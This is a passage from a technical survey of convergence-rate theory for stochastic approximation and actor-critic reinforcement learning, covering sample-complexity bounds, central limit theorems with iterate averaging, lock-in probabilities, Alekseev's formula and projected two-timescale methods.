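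The remaining constants are enormous. For the critic that averages over next actions, the number of samples is of order

m²k² log(1/ε) / [(1 − γ)¹⁴ π_min⁴ μ_min⁴ log(1/ρ) ε²],

with m actions, k states, smallest action probability π_min, smallest state frequency μ_min and mixing rate ρ of the behaviour policy. For ten equally frequent states, two equally likely actions and γ = 0.9, the factors other than ε and the logarithms multiply to about 6 × 10²¹. The corresponding factor in the Q-learning bound of the previous section is 8 × 10⁸, although that bound concerns the estimated values, not the policy. Hamza and Chen expect that better techniques would reduce the dependence on these quantities.

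The condition on the step sizes is just as extreme. With the paper's general lower bounds for its constants, the actor's step size in the same example must be below about 4 × 10^(−11) times the critic's. The method counts as single-timescale because this ratio is constant, but a two-timescale ratio of n^(−1/5) would take about 10⁵² iterations to become that small.

A minimal assumption also does not guarantee enough exploration in practice. Suppose 20 states form a corridor in which one action leads to the next state and the other leads back to the start. A behaviour policy that chooses between the two actions uniformly at random spends about two millionths of its time in the last state, so μ_min^(−4) alone is about 8 × 10²².

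The theorem does not extend to linear features because the critic learns off-policy. An off-policy critic with linear features can diverge even if the policy never changes, as in the two-state example at γ = 0.9. On-policy data prevent that divergence but bring back the dependence on the actor's policy.

### Variants from 2025 and 2026

Panda and Bhatnagar (2025), in *Improving Sample Complexity of Critic-Actor Algorithms*, reverse the usual timescales so that the actor moves faster than the critic and adapts to the current value estimates before they change much. This imitates value iteration, which improves the values using the best current actions, instead of policy iteration. An earlier analysis of this critic-actor method needed ε^(−(2+δ)) samples, where δ > 0 depends on the separation between the step sizes. Panda and Bhatnagar choose new step sizes that reduce this to about ε^(−2),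 for linear features and a single trajectory. They prefer two timescales because, they argue, single-timescale methods have no guarantee of almost sure stability. Their theorem still assumes one λ and one mixing rate for all policies.

*Finite-Time Analysis of Importance-Corrected Momentum Actor-Critic over a Markovian Trajectory* (Dong, Wang and Cui, 2026) changes both the actor and critic updates. The algorithm divides a single trajectory into frames of T transitions. A regularised least-squares fit to one frame supplies the critic for the next, so the critic needs no step size. The actor follows a running average of past gradient estimates, corrected for later changes in the policy. The average gradient norm over K updates falls like K^(−1/3) if the length of each actor step is bounded regardless of the size of the gradient, and like K^(−1/4) for ordinary steps.

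In both cases it falls only to a floor that may be positive. One part of the floor is a bias from how states are weighted. The discounted gradient weights states by how soon the policy reaches them from the start, whereas states appear in a long trajectory at their stationary frequencies. Dong and colleagues note that practical implementations share this bias. The second part comes from the finite frames and shrinks at least as fast as 1/T.

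The table lists the main bounds, ignoring logarithmic factors. The meaning of ε changes from row to row.

| Result | Setting | Quantity to bring to order ε | Sample complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Restarted TD(0) critic, finite spaces, independent samples | Smallest squared gradient so far | ε^(−4) |
| Wu and colleagues | Two timescales, linear features, one trajectory | Smallest expected squared gradient so far, above the approximation error | ε^(−2.5) |
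| Chen and Zhao | Constant step ratio, linear features, one trajectory | Stationarity of the policy | ε^(−2) |
| Hamza and Chen | Constant step ratio, tables, one trajectory from a fixed policy | Expected gap between the last policy's values and the optimal ones | ε^(−2) |
| Dong and colleagues | Momentum, linear least-squares critic, one trajectory | Average expected gradient norm, above the floor | ε^(−3) or ε^(−4), for fixed T |

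The last row looks worse than it is because its bound is for the gradient norm rather than its square. To reach a gradient norm of ε, the bound of Wu and colleagues would require ε^(−5) samples. On the squared scale, the exponent of 4 for ordinary steps corresponds to ε^(−2), and the exponent of 3 for limited steps corresponds to ε^(−1.5).

All these critics are linear or tabular. Wu and colleagues cite a 2020 proof by Wang and colleagues of global convergence when the actor and critic are both overparameterised neural networks, with far more weights than the task needs. Chen and Zhao classify this method as double-loop, so the critic again learns while the policy is held fixed. Panda and Bhatnagar ran their single-loop algorithm with neural networks and found it competitive with well-known methods, but their theorem covers only the linear version.

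## Rates obtained from the ODE method itself

Most of the finite-time bounds in the last two sections come from one-step inequalities for a squared error, without comparing the iterates to an ODE solution. The ODE method also gives rates. Some describe the error only in the limit, while others give the probability that the iterates stay close to an ODE solution over a given part of the run.

### The central limit theorem and averaging

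Close to x*, the mean field is almost linear, and the error settles at a size of order √a(n), where the pull towards x* balances the noise. Let A be the matrix of partial derivatives of h at x*, let Γ be the long-run covariance of the update noise there, and let κ be the limit of 1/a(n+1) − 1/a(n). If A + (κ/2)I is Hurwitz, then under further conditions on h and the noise, (x(n) − x*)/√a(n) converges in distribution to a Gaussian variable with mean zero. Its covariance Σ solves

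(A + (κ/2)I)Σ + Σ(A + (κ/2)I)ᵀ + Γ = 0.

This is the central limit theorem for stochastic approximation. Step sizes n^(−η) with η < 1 give κ = 0, and step sizes g/n give κ = 1/g.

In one dimension, with h(x) = −c(x − x*) and independent noise of variance σ², the equation gives Σ = σ²/(2c − κ). With steps of g/n, the mean-square error is therefore close to g²σ²/((2cg − 1)n) for large n, if cg > 1/2. The one-state TD example with γ = 0.9 has c = 0.1. If the reward has variance 1, the limits are as follows.

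| Step size | Limit of n times the mean-square error |
|---|---|
| 1/n | Infinite |
| 5.5/n | 303 |
| 10/n | 100 |
| 20/n | 133 |
| 100/n | 526 |

The best constant is g = 1/c. Making g too large increases the error by a moderate factor, but the error no longer shrinks at the 1/n rate if g is below 1/(2c). As before, the user would have to know c to choose g well.

The combination of larger steps and averaging that Bach and Moulines recommend gets around this. David Ruppert and Boris Polyak had found it independently around 1990. Konda (2002), in *Actor-Critic Algorithms*, explains why it works by treating the average x̄(n) of the iterates as the slow variable of a two-timescale recursion:

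x(n+1) = x(n) + a(n)[A(x(n) − x*) + M(n+1)],

x̄(n+1) = x̄(n) + (1/(n+1))[x(n) − x̄(n)].

Because n·a(n) tends to infinity, x̄ changes on the slower timescale. Konda proves that the slow variable of a linear two-timescale recursion has the same asymptotic covariance as if the fast variable always equaled the value that makes the bracketed term in its update zero. Here that value is x* − A⁻¹M(n+1). The average therefore behaves like a running average of independent values with mean x* and covariance A⁻¹Γ(A⁻¹)ᵀ, so its covariance is about A⁻¹Γ(A⁻¹)ᵀ/n. In the one-state example this is 100/n, the best value in the table, and the method does not require knowing c. In several dimensions, no choice of step sizes gives a smaller asymptotic covariance.

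Borkar and colleagues proved that the covariance of the average, multiplied by n, converges to this optimal matrix under Markovian noise as well, for step sizes n^(−η) with 1/2 < η < 1. They assume the stronger of their two drift conditions on the chain. In the two-state TD example, c = 0.295 and Γ ≈ 5.17, so after a million transitions the averaged weight has a standard deviation of about 0.008. With step sizes n^(−0.6), the last weight has a standard deviation of about 0.047.

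### What the asymptotic covariance leaves out

These results help a user choose between step sizes, but they do not bound the error at a given n. The theorem does not estimate how soon the Gaussian approximation becomes accurate. Borkar and colleagues include bounds on the approximation's error at finite n among their open questions.

The approximation can be very misleading, as in the queue example, where Borkar and colleagues suggest that a central limit theorem with variance 1 might hold even though the mean-square error tends to infinity. In their simulations with an arrival-to-service ratio of 6/7, they had to set aside nearly a third of the samples as outliers before comparing the rest with the Gaussian density.

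Asymptotic analysis can also rank algorithms in the wrong order for a finite run. Konda bounds the asymptotic variance of TD(λ) by an expression that increases with λ, which suggests that λ = 0 is best. But Konda reports that two earlier studies of tabular TD, by Singh and Dayan and by Kearns and Singh, found that the error after a finite number of steps is a U-shaped function of λ. The value of λ that minimizes this error approaches zero only as the number of steps grows. Konda concedes that one would need to estimate how long the initial phase lasts to know which analysis applies.

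Konda also used the asymptotic variance to compare actor-critic algorithms with stochastic gradient methods that have no critic. If the critic uses only the compatible features, the two have the same asymptotic rate. Adding suitable features gives the actor-critic algorithm a better rate.

### Rates along almost every run

An almost sure rate rules out large errors recurring forever in a single run. A central limit theorem does not, because it describes only the distribution of the error at one late iteration. As noted in the first section, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove that for steps of order n^(−η) with η < 1, n^ζ e(n)² tends to zero almost surely for every ζ below 2η − 1. For steps of g/(n+1), they prove the same for every ζ below the smaller of 1 and 2cg, where 1 − c is the contraction factor of the averaged update. In the one-state example at γ = 0.9, this allows every ζ below 0.2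 when g = 1, and every ζ below 1 when g is at least 5. The bound on ζ reaches 1 at cg = 1/2, which is also the threshold in the central limit theorem.

Markovian noise is the main difficulty in their proof. Take the recursion

x(n+1) = x(n) + a(n)[−x(n) + Y(n)],

where Y is the earlier chain that takes the values +1 and −1 and keeps its value with probability 0.9. If Y(n) = 1 and x(n) lies between 0 and 1, the next iterate is certain to be further from zero. The squared distance then grows by an amount of order a(n), too much for the Robbins-Siegmund theorem. Such increases cancel in expectation over a long stretch, which is enough for a mean-square bound but not for a statement about single runs.

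Liu and colleagues add a correction to the Lyapunov function. In this example it becomes

V(n) = ½x(n)² + 5a(n)x(n)Y(n) + Ka(n)².

Given Y(n), the expected sum of the present and all future noise is (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …)Y(n) = 5Y(n). With K = 12.5, V(n) is exactly half the square of x(n) + 5a(n)Y(n), which is roughly where the iterate will be once the predictable part of the noise has acted. In general, the solution of the chain's Poisson equation takes the place of 5Y(n), and the smoothed norm that Chen and colleagues used for Q-learning takes the place of ½x². The authors call the result a Poisson-Moreau drift. It satisfies

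E[V(n+1) | past] ≤ (1 − μa(n) + Cr(n))V(n) + Cr(n),

where μ and C are positive constants and r(n) = a(n)² + |a(n+1) − a(n)|. Only terms of order a(n)² now work against convergence.

An earlier proof by Qian and colleagues tracked the iterates only at selected times, as the machine-checked proof for TD(0) does, and required η > 2/3. At η = 0.9 it gave exponents up to 0.35, whereas the new proof gives exponents up to 0.8. The new rate is still not tight, since the same inequality gives a mean-square error of order n^(−0.9) at η = 0.9. For steps of order 1/n, the law of the iterated logarithm suggests a rate of (log log n)/n, which Tadić proved for linear TD in 2002 under special assumptions.

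The constant in these rates, like the iteration from which they hold, depends on the run.

### Lock-in probability

Some results in the ODE tradition fix an iteration and then bound a probability. Suppose the ODE has several attractors, and at iteration n₀ the iterate lies in a bounded set B from which ODE solutions lead to one of them. The lock-in probability is the probability that the iterates converge to that attractor. *On the convergence, lock-in probability and sample complexity of stochastic approximation* (Kamal, 2010) describes an estimate of this probability by Borkar.

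The proof divides algorithmic time into blocks, as the tracking proof does. There is a δ > 0 such that if a block starts in B and the iterates stay within δ of the restarted ODE solution, the next block also starts in B. If the iterates stay within δ in every block, they remain bounded and converge to the attractor. The probability of failure is therefore at most the sum, over all blocks, of the probability that the noise in that block is too large. If the noise variance is at most a constant multiple of 1 + |x|², this sum is of order Σ_{k≥n₀} a(k)².

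The two-well example h(x) = x − x³, with steps of 1/(n+1) and noise of +1 or −1, shows how much the bound depends on the noise assumption. If x(1,000) = 1, the iterates cannot reach 0 unless the accumulated noise later exceeds about 1/2 in size, because the drift pushes towards 1 from both sides. Kolmogorov's inequality, which uses only the variance, limits the probability of this to about 0.4 per cent, whereas the Azuma-Hoeffding inequality, which relies on the noise being bounded, limits it to about 10^(−54).

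Kamal obtained an exponentially small failure probability without bounded noise, assuming only that the noise relative to 1 + |x| has exponential tails. From this result he derived a sample complexity that holds only for n₀ "large enough", where the threshold depends on B, the constant from Gronwall's inequality, and other quantities. *Dynamics of stochastic approximation with iterate-dependent Markov noise under verifiable conditions* (2016) gives lock-in and sample complexity estimates for chains whose transitions depend on the iterate.

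Lock-in estimates can also prove convergence. The iterates are tight if, for every ε > 0, some bounded set contains x(n) with probability at least 1 − ε at every n. Iterates with bounded mean-square error are tight. Kamal proves that tight iterates converge with probability one if, for every bounded set around the attractor, the lock-in probability tends to 1 as n₀ grows. This is because, when n₀ is large, x(n₀) is very likely to be in such a set and the iterates are very likely to converge from there.

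### Alekseev's formula

Borkar's and Kamal's estimates use Gronwall's inequality, which does not account for the contraction of the ODE. *A Concentration Bound for Stochastic Approximation via Alekseev's Formula* (Thoppe and Borkar, 2015) replaces that inequality with an exact expression for the gap between the iterates and the ODE solution.

Consider the ODE dx/dt = h(x) and a perturbed path y with dy/dt = h(y) + g(t) and the same starting point at time t₀. Follow y until some time s, then switch the perturbation off and follow the ODE until time t. As s moves from t₀ to t, the end point moves from the pure ODE solution x(t) to y(t). Postponing the switch by ds displaces the path by g(s)ds at time s. The ODE carries this displacement forward and multiplies it by a matrix Φ(t, s), the derivative of the end point at time t with respect to the position y(s). Adding up the displacements gives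 Alekseev's formula:

y(t) = x(t) + ∫ Φ(t, s)g(s) ds,

with s running from t₀ to t. For a linear h(x) = Ax, Φ(t, s) is e^(A(t−s)).

In stochastic approximation, y is the path through the iterates and g contains the noise and the discretisation error. Near an equilibrium where the Jacobian of h is Hurwitz, the norm of Φ(t, s) is at most a constant times e^(−λ(t−s)) for some λ > 0, so the effect of old noise fades. For the field (−0.01x₁, −x₂), Gronwall's inequality gave a bound of 10¹⁰⁰ on the factor by which the noise could grow, whereas the norm of Φ never exceeds 1.

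The proof then has to control a sum of the form

Σ exp(−λ(t(n) − t(k+1)))a(k)M(k+1)

instead of the unweighted sum Σ a(k)M(k+1). For noise of variance 1, the weighted sum has a variance of about a(n)/(2λ), which tends to zero whenever a(n) does. Square-summable steps are therefore unnecessary. With steps of n^(−0.4) the variance of the unweighted sum grows without limit, but with λ = 1 the weighted sum has a standard deviation of only about 0.045 after a million iterations.

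The theorem assumes that x(n₀) lies in B and that n₀ exceeds a threshold that depends on the desired accuracy ε. With high probability, the iterates are within ε of x* after algorithmic time of order log(1/ε) and stay there forever. The table below compares the failure probabilities for steps of 1/(n+1)^μ and fixed ε, up to constants and, in the last row, a power of n₀.

| Estimate | Noise | Exponents μ | Failure probability |
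|---|---|---|---|
| Borkar | Bounded variance relative to 1 + \|x\|² | 1/2 < μ ≤ 1 | n₀^(−(2μ−1)) |
| Borkar | Bounded relative to 1 + \|x\| | 1/2 < μ ≤ 1 | exp(−C·n₀^(2μ−1)) |
| Kamal | Exponential tails relative to 1 + \|x\| | 1/2 < μ ≤ 1 | exp(−C·n₀^((2μ−1)/4)) |
| Thoppe and Borkar | Exponential tails that may depend on x | 0 < μ ≤ 1 | exp(−C·n₀^(μ/2)) |

Thoppe and Borkar's estimate improves on Kamal's for every μ, and on the estimate for bounded noise when μ is between 1/2 and 2/3, but it also requires h to be twice continuously differentiable near x*.

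This comes closer to a finite-time guarantee than the earlier results, since n₀ is fixed and the probability covers all later iterations at once. But C and the threshold for n₀ depend on quantities the user does not know, such as the eigenvalues of the Jacobian at x*.

The condition that x(n₀) lies in B is a further limitation. Thoppe and Borkar discuss projecting the iterates onto B, starting in B with smaller steps, and adding noise until an oracle reports that the iterate has entered B. All three require knowing roughly where the equilibrium is.

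### Two timescales with a projected actor

In September 2026, Singh, Borkar and Moulines (2026), in *Finite-Time Concentration and Convergence Rates for Projected Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation*, applied the block argument to a setting that includes an actor learning from its own policy's data. Their recursions are

x(n+1) = x(n) + a(n)[H(Y(n), x(n), θ(n)) − x(n) + M(n+1)],

θ(n+1) = Π(θ(n) + b(n)[f(Y(n), x(n), θ(n)) + M′(n+1)]),

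where Π projects onto a bounded convex polyhedron and b(n)/a(n) tends to zero. The chain Y has finitely many states, and its transition probabilities depend on θ(n), which the theorem of Mahadevan and colleagues did not allow. For each fixed θ, the average of H must be a contraction in x, with the same factor below 1 for every θ. Its fixed point is x*(θ). The slow recursion needs no contraction for the tracking bounds. Singh and colleagues also assume that the expected time to reach some reference state is bounded uniformly in θ, and that the fast iterates never leave a fixed bounded set.

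Each block covers about T units of slow time. Suppose one starts at iteration m. For any δ > 0, the fast error |x(n) − x*(θ(n))| within the block is at most

W(n)|x(m) − x*(θ(m))| + C(δ + a(m) + b(m)/a(m)),

except with a probability of at most 2dK·exp(−c′δ²/a(m)), where d is the dimension of x and K the number of iterations in the block. W(n) is the contraction since the start of the block. The terms in the second bracket bound the martingale noise, the remainder from the Markovian noise, and the lag behind the moving target.

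The contraction over a block can be strong. With slow steps of 1/n, fast steps of n^(−2/3), a contraction factor of 0.9 and T = 1, the initial error falls to about 30 per cent of its starting value over a block that starts at iteration 1,000, and to about 7 millionths over one that starts at iteration one million.

The slow variable should follow the projected ODE, but the ODE's vector field can jump at the boundary. If θ must not fall below zero and the drift is −1, θ moves at speed 1 just above zero and at speed 0 at zero. Neither Gronwall's inequality nor Alekseev's formula applies directly to such a field. Singh and colleagues instead compare the paths that θ and the ODE solution would take without the boundary, then apply the Skorokhod map, which turns an unconstrained path into a constrained one. For the constraint θ ≥ 0, the map adds to v(t) the largest amount by which the path v has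 been below zero up to time t. If two unconstrained paths differ by at most r, the constrained paths differ by at most 2r. A similar bound holds for a polyhedron, with its own constant in place of 2.

They thus show that over each block, θ stays within a constant times δ + δ′ + a(m) + b(m)/a(m) of the projected ODE solution that starts at θ(m). The δ′ term allows for the slow noise and has its own failure probability.

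### From blocks to convergence rates

To get from tracking to convergence, Singh and colleagues assume a Lipschitz function J that is zero exactly at the equilibria of the projected ODE, never increases along its solutions, and shrinks by at least a fixed factor ρ < 1 over T units of time. If J_m is the value of J(θ) at the start of the m-th block and d_m is the tracking error in that block, then

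J_(m+1) ≤ ρJ_m + Cd_m.

J does not have to contract at every moment, and the slow update does not have to be a contraction.

Let the fast steps be of order n^(−ν) and the slow steps of order n^(−σ), with 1/2 < ν < σ ≤ 1. If δ and δ′ shrink slowly enough that the blocks' failure probabilities have a finite sum, then almost every run has only finitely many failures. The tracking error is of order n^(−r), up to a factor √(log n), where r is the smaller of ν/2 and σ − ν. The squares of n^(−ν/2) and n^(−(σ−ν)) are the noise and drift terms that Wu and colleagues found for the critic. The two exponents are equal at ν = 2σ/3, so r approaches 1/3 as σ approaches 1, for both the fast error and J.

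At σ = 1, the fast error still has exponent 1/3, but the exponent for J cannot exceed −ln(ρ)/T. If J falls by only 10 per cent per unit of slow time, the exponent is about 0.105.

If J shrinks more slowly than by a constant factor per block, the rates are lower. In the earlier example of minimising x⁴, the ODE is dθ/dt = −4θ³, and |θ| falls by an amount of order |θ|³ over a block. The best exponent for |θ| is then 1/11, and at σ = 1 the bound decays only like 1/√(log n), consistent with the earlier calculation.

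Two stronger assumptions raise the exponent for the fast and slow errors to 1/2, with fast steps of order (log n)/n and slow steps of order 1/n. Both errors are then of order (log n)/√n. The first assumption is that the averaged slow update is a contraction in the Euclidean norm. The second is that θ is confined to a box, the equilibria form a face of the box, the drift pushes strictly outwards against that face, and x*(θ) is the same everywhere on it.

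θ converges faster to an equilibrium on the boundary than to one in the interior, because the drift quickly pushes θ back when noise moves it away from the boundary. The distance from the equilibrium is of order b(n) log n on the boundary and √b(n) in the interior. With b(n) = 1/n, after a million iterations b(n) log n is about 0.00001 and √b(n) is 0.001.

### The actor-critic corollary

Singh and colleagues apply the boundary result to an actor-critic algorithm with discounted costs on a single trajectory. The critic is tabular, with one value per state. The actor is a softmax policy with one parameter θ(s, u) for each state and action, kept between −B and B, and it chooses action u in state s with probability proportional to e^(θ(s,u)). After each transition, the critic adds a(n)δ to the value of the visited state and the actor subtracts b(n)δ from the parameter of the chosen action, where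 δ is the temporal difference.

The value gap of a policy is the sum, over all states, of its expected discounted cost minus that of the best policy in the class. With the logarithmically separated steps, this gap is of order (log n)/n with probability one, and the critic's error is of order (log n)/√n. Hamza and Chen bounded the expected gap of the last policy by order 1/√n, up to logarithms. The faster rate is possible because the best parameters lie on the boundary of the box. The drift holds the parameters there less firmly when rejected actions are nearly as good as the best ones, which worsens the constants but doesn't change the exponent.

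A tabular critic also stays bounded. Each update replaces V(s) by a weighted average of V(s) and a cost plus γV(s′), so values that start within the range of possible discounted costs stay there. Linear features don't guarantee this, so one would have to project the critic's weights. Singh and colleagues' extension with projection requires a contraction in the Euclidean norm.

The comparison is with the best policy in the class, which cannot be deterministic. With k states, m actions and costs of at most c_max, restricting the parameters adds at most

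2k(m − 1)c_max·e^(−2B)/(1 − γ)²

to the total cost. For ten states, two actions, costs of at most 1 and γ = 0.9, keeping this below 0.1 requires B ≈ 4.95. The proof's lower bound on the action probabilities is then 1/40,000. This bound enters the estimate of how quickly the actor's ODE reaches the optimal face, so a smaller restriction error comes at the price of worse constants.

The single-block bounds on the critic's tracking error and the actor's distance from the projected ODE hold at finite n, with explicit failure probabilities and constants that depend on the decision process. The restriction error does not depend on n. The convergence rates, including the (log n)/n value gap, hold with probability one, but their constants and starting times vary from run to run.

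The proof of the rates near 1/3 also gives a probability bound that the theorem does not state. Singh and colleagues choose δ and δ′ so that the m-th block fails with probability at most 1/(m+2)². The probability that any block from m on fails is therefore at most 1/(m+1), and if none fails, the inequality for J holds from block m on with known constants. With slow steps of 1/n and T = 1, this bound falls to 5 per cent only at block 19, near iteration 180 million. Steps with σ < 1 reach that block much sooner, and stricter choices of δ and δ′ would lower the failure probability but increase the tracking error.

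### The fraction of the run spent near the equilibrium

In a November 2026 paper, Katselis studies how the iterates are distributed over the whole run. The occupation measure after n iterations assigns to each region the fraction of iterates that fell in it. If the iterates converge to x*, this measure approaches a point mass at x*. Katselis measures the distance between the two by the 2-Wasserstein distance W, which here is the root-mean-square distance of all past iterates from x*. The fraction of iterates further than r from x* is therefore at most W²/r².

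If the noise is a martingale difference sequence and a Lyapunov function decreases exponentially along the ODE, W tends to zero with probability one. For step sizes of order n^(−η) with 1/2 < η < 1, the expected value of W is of order n^(−η/2). Weighting each iterate in proportion to its step size slows the rate to n^(−(1−η)/2), because the early iterates keep a large weight. At η = 0.6, the two rates are n^(−0.3) and n^(−0.2). Both follow from the earlier mean-square bound in algorithmic time. Their proof uses the ODE only to identify the limit, not to track the iterates.
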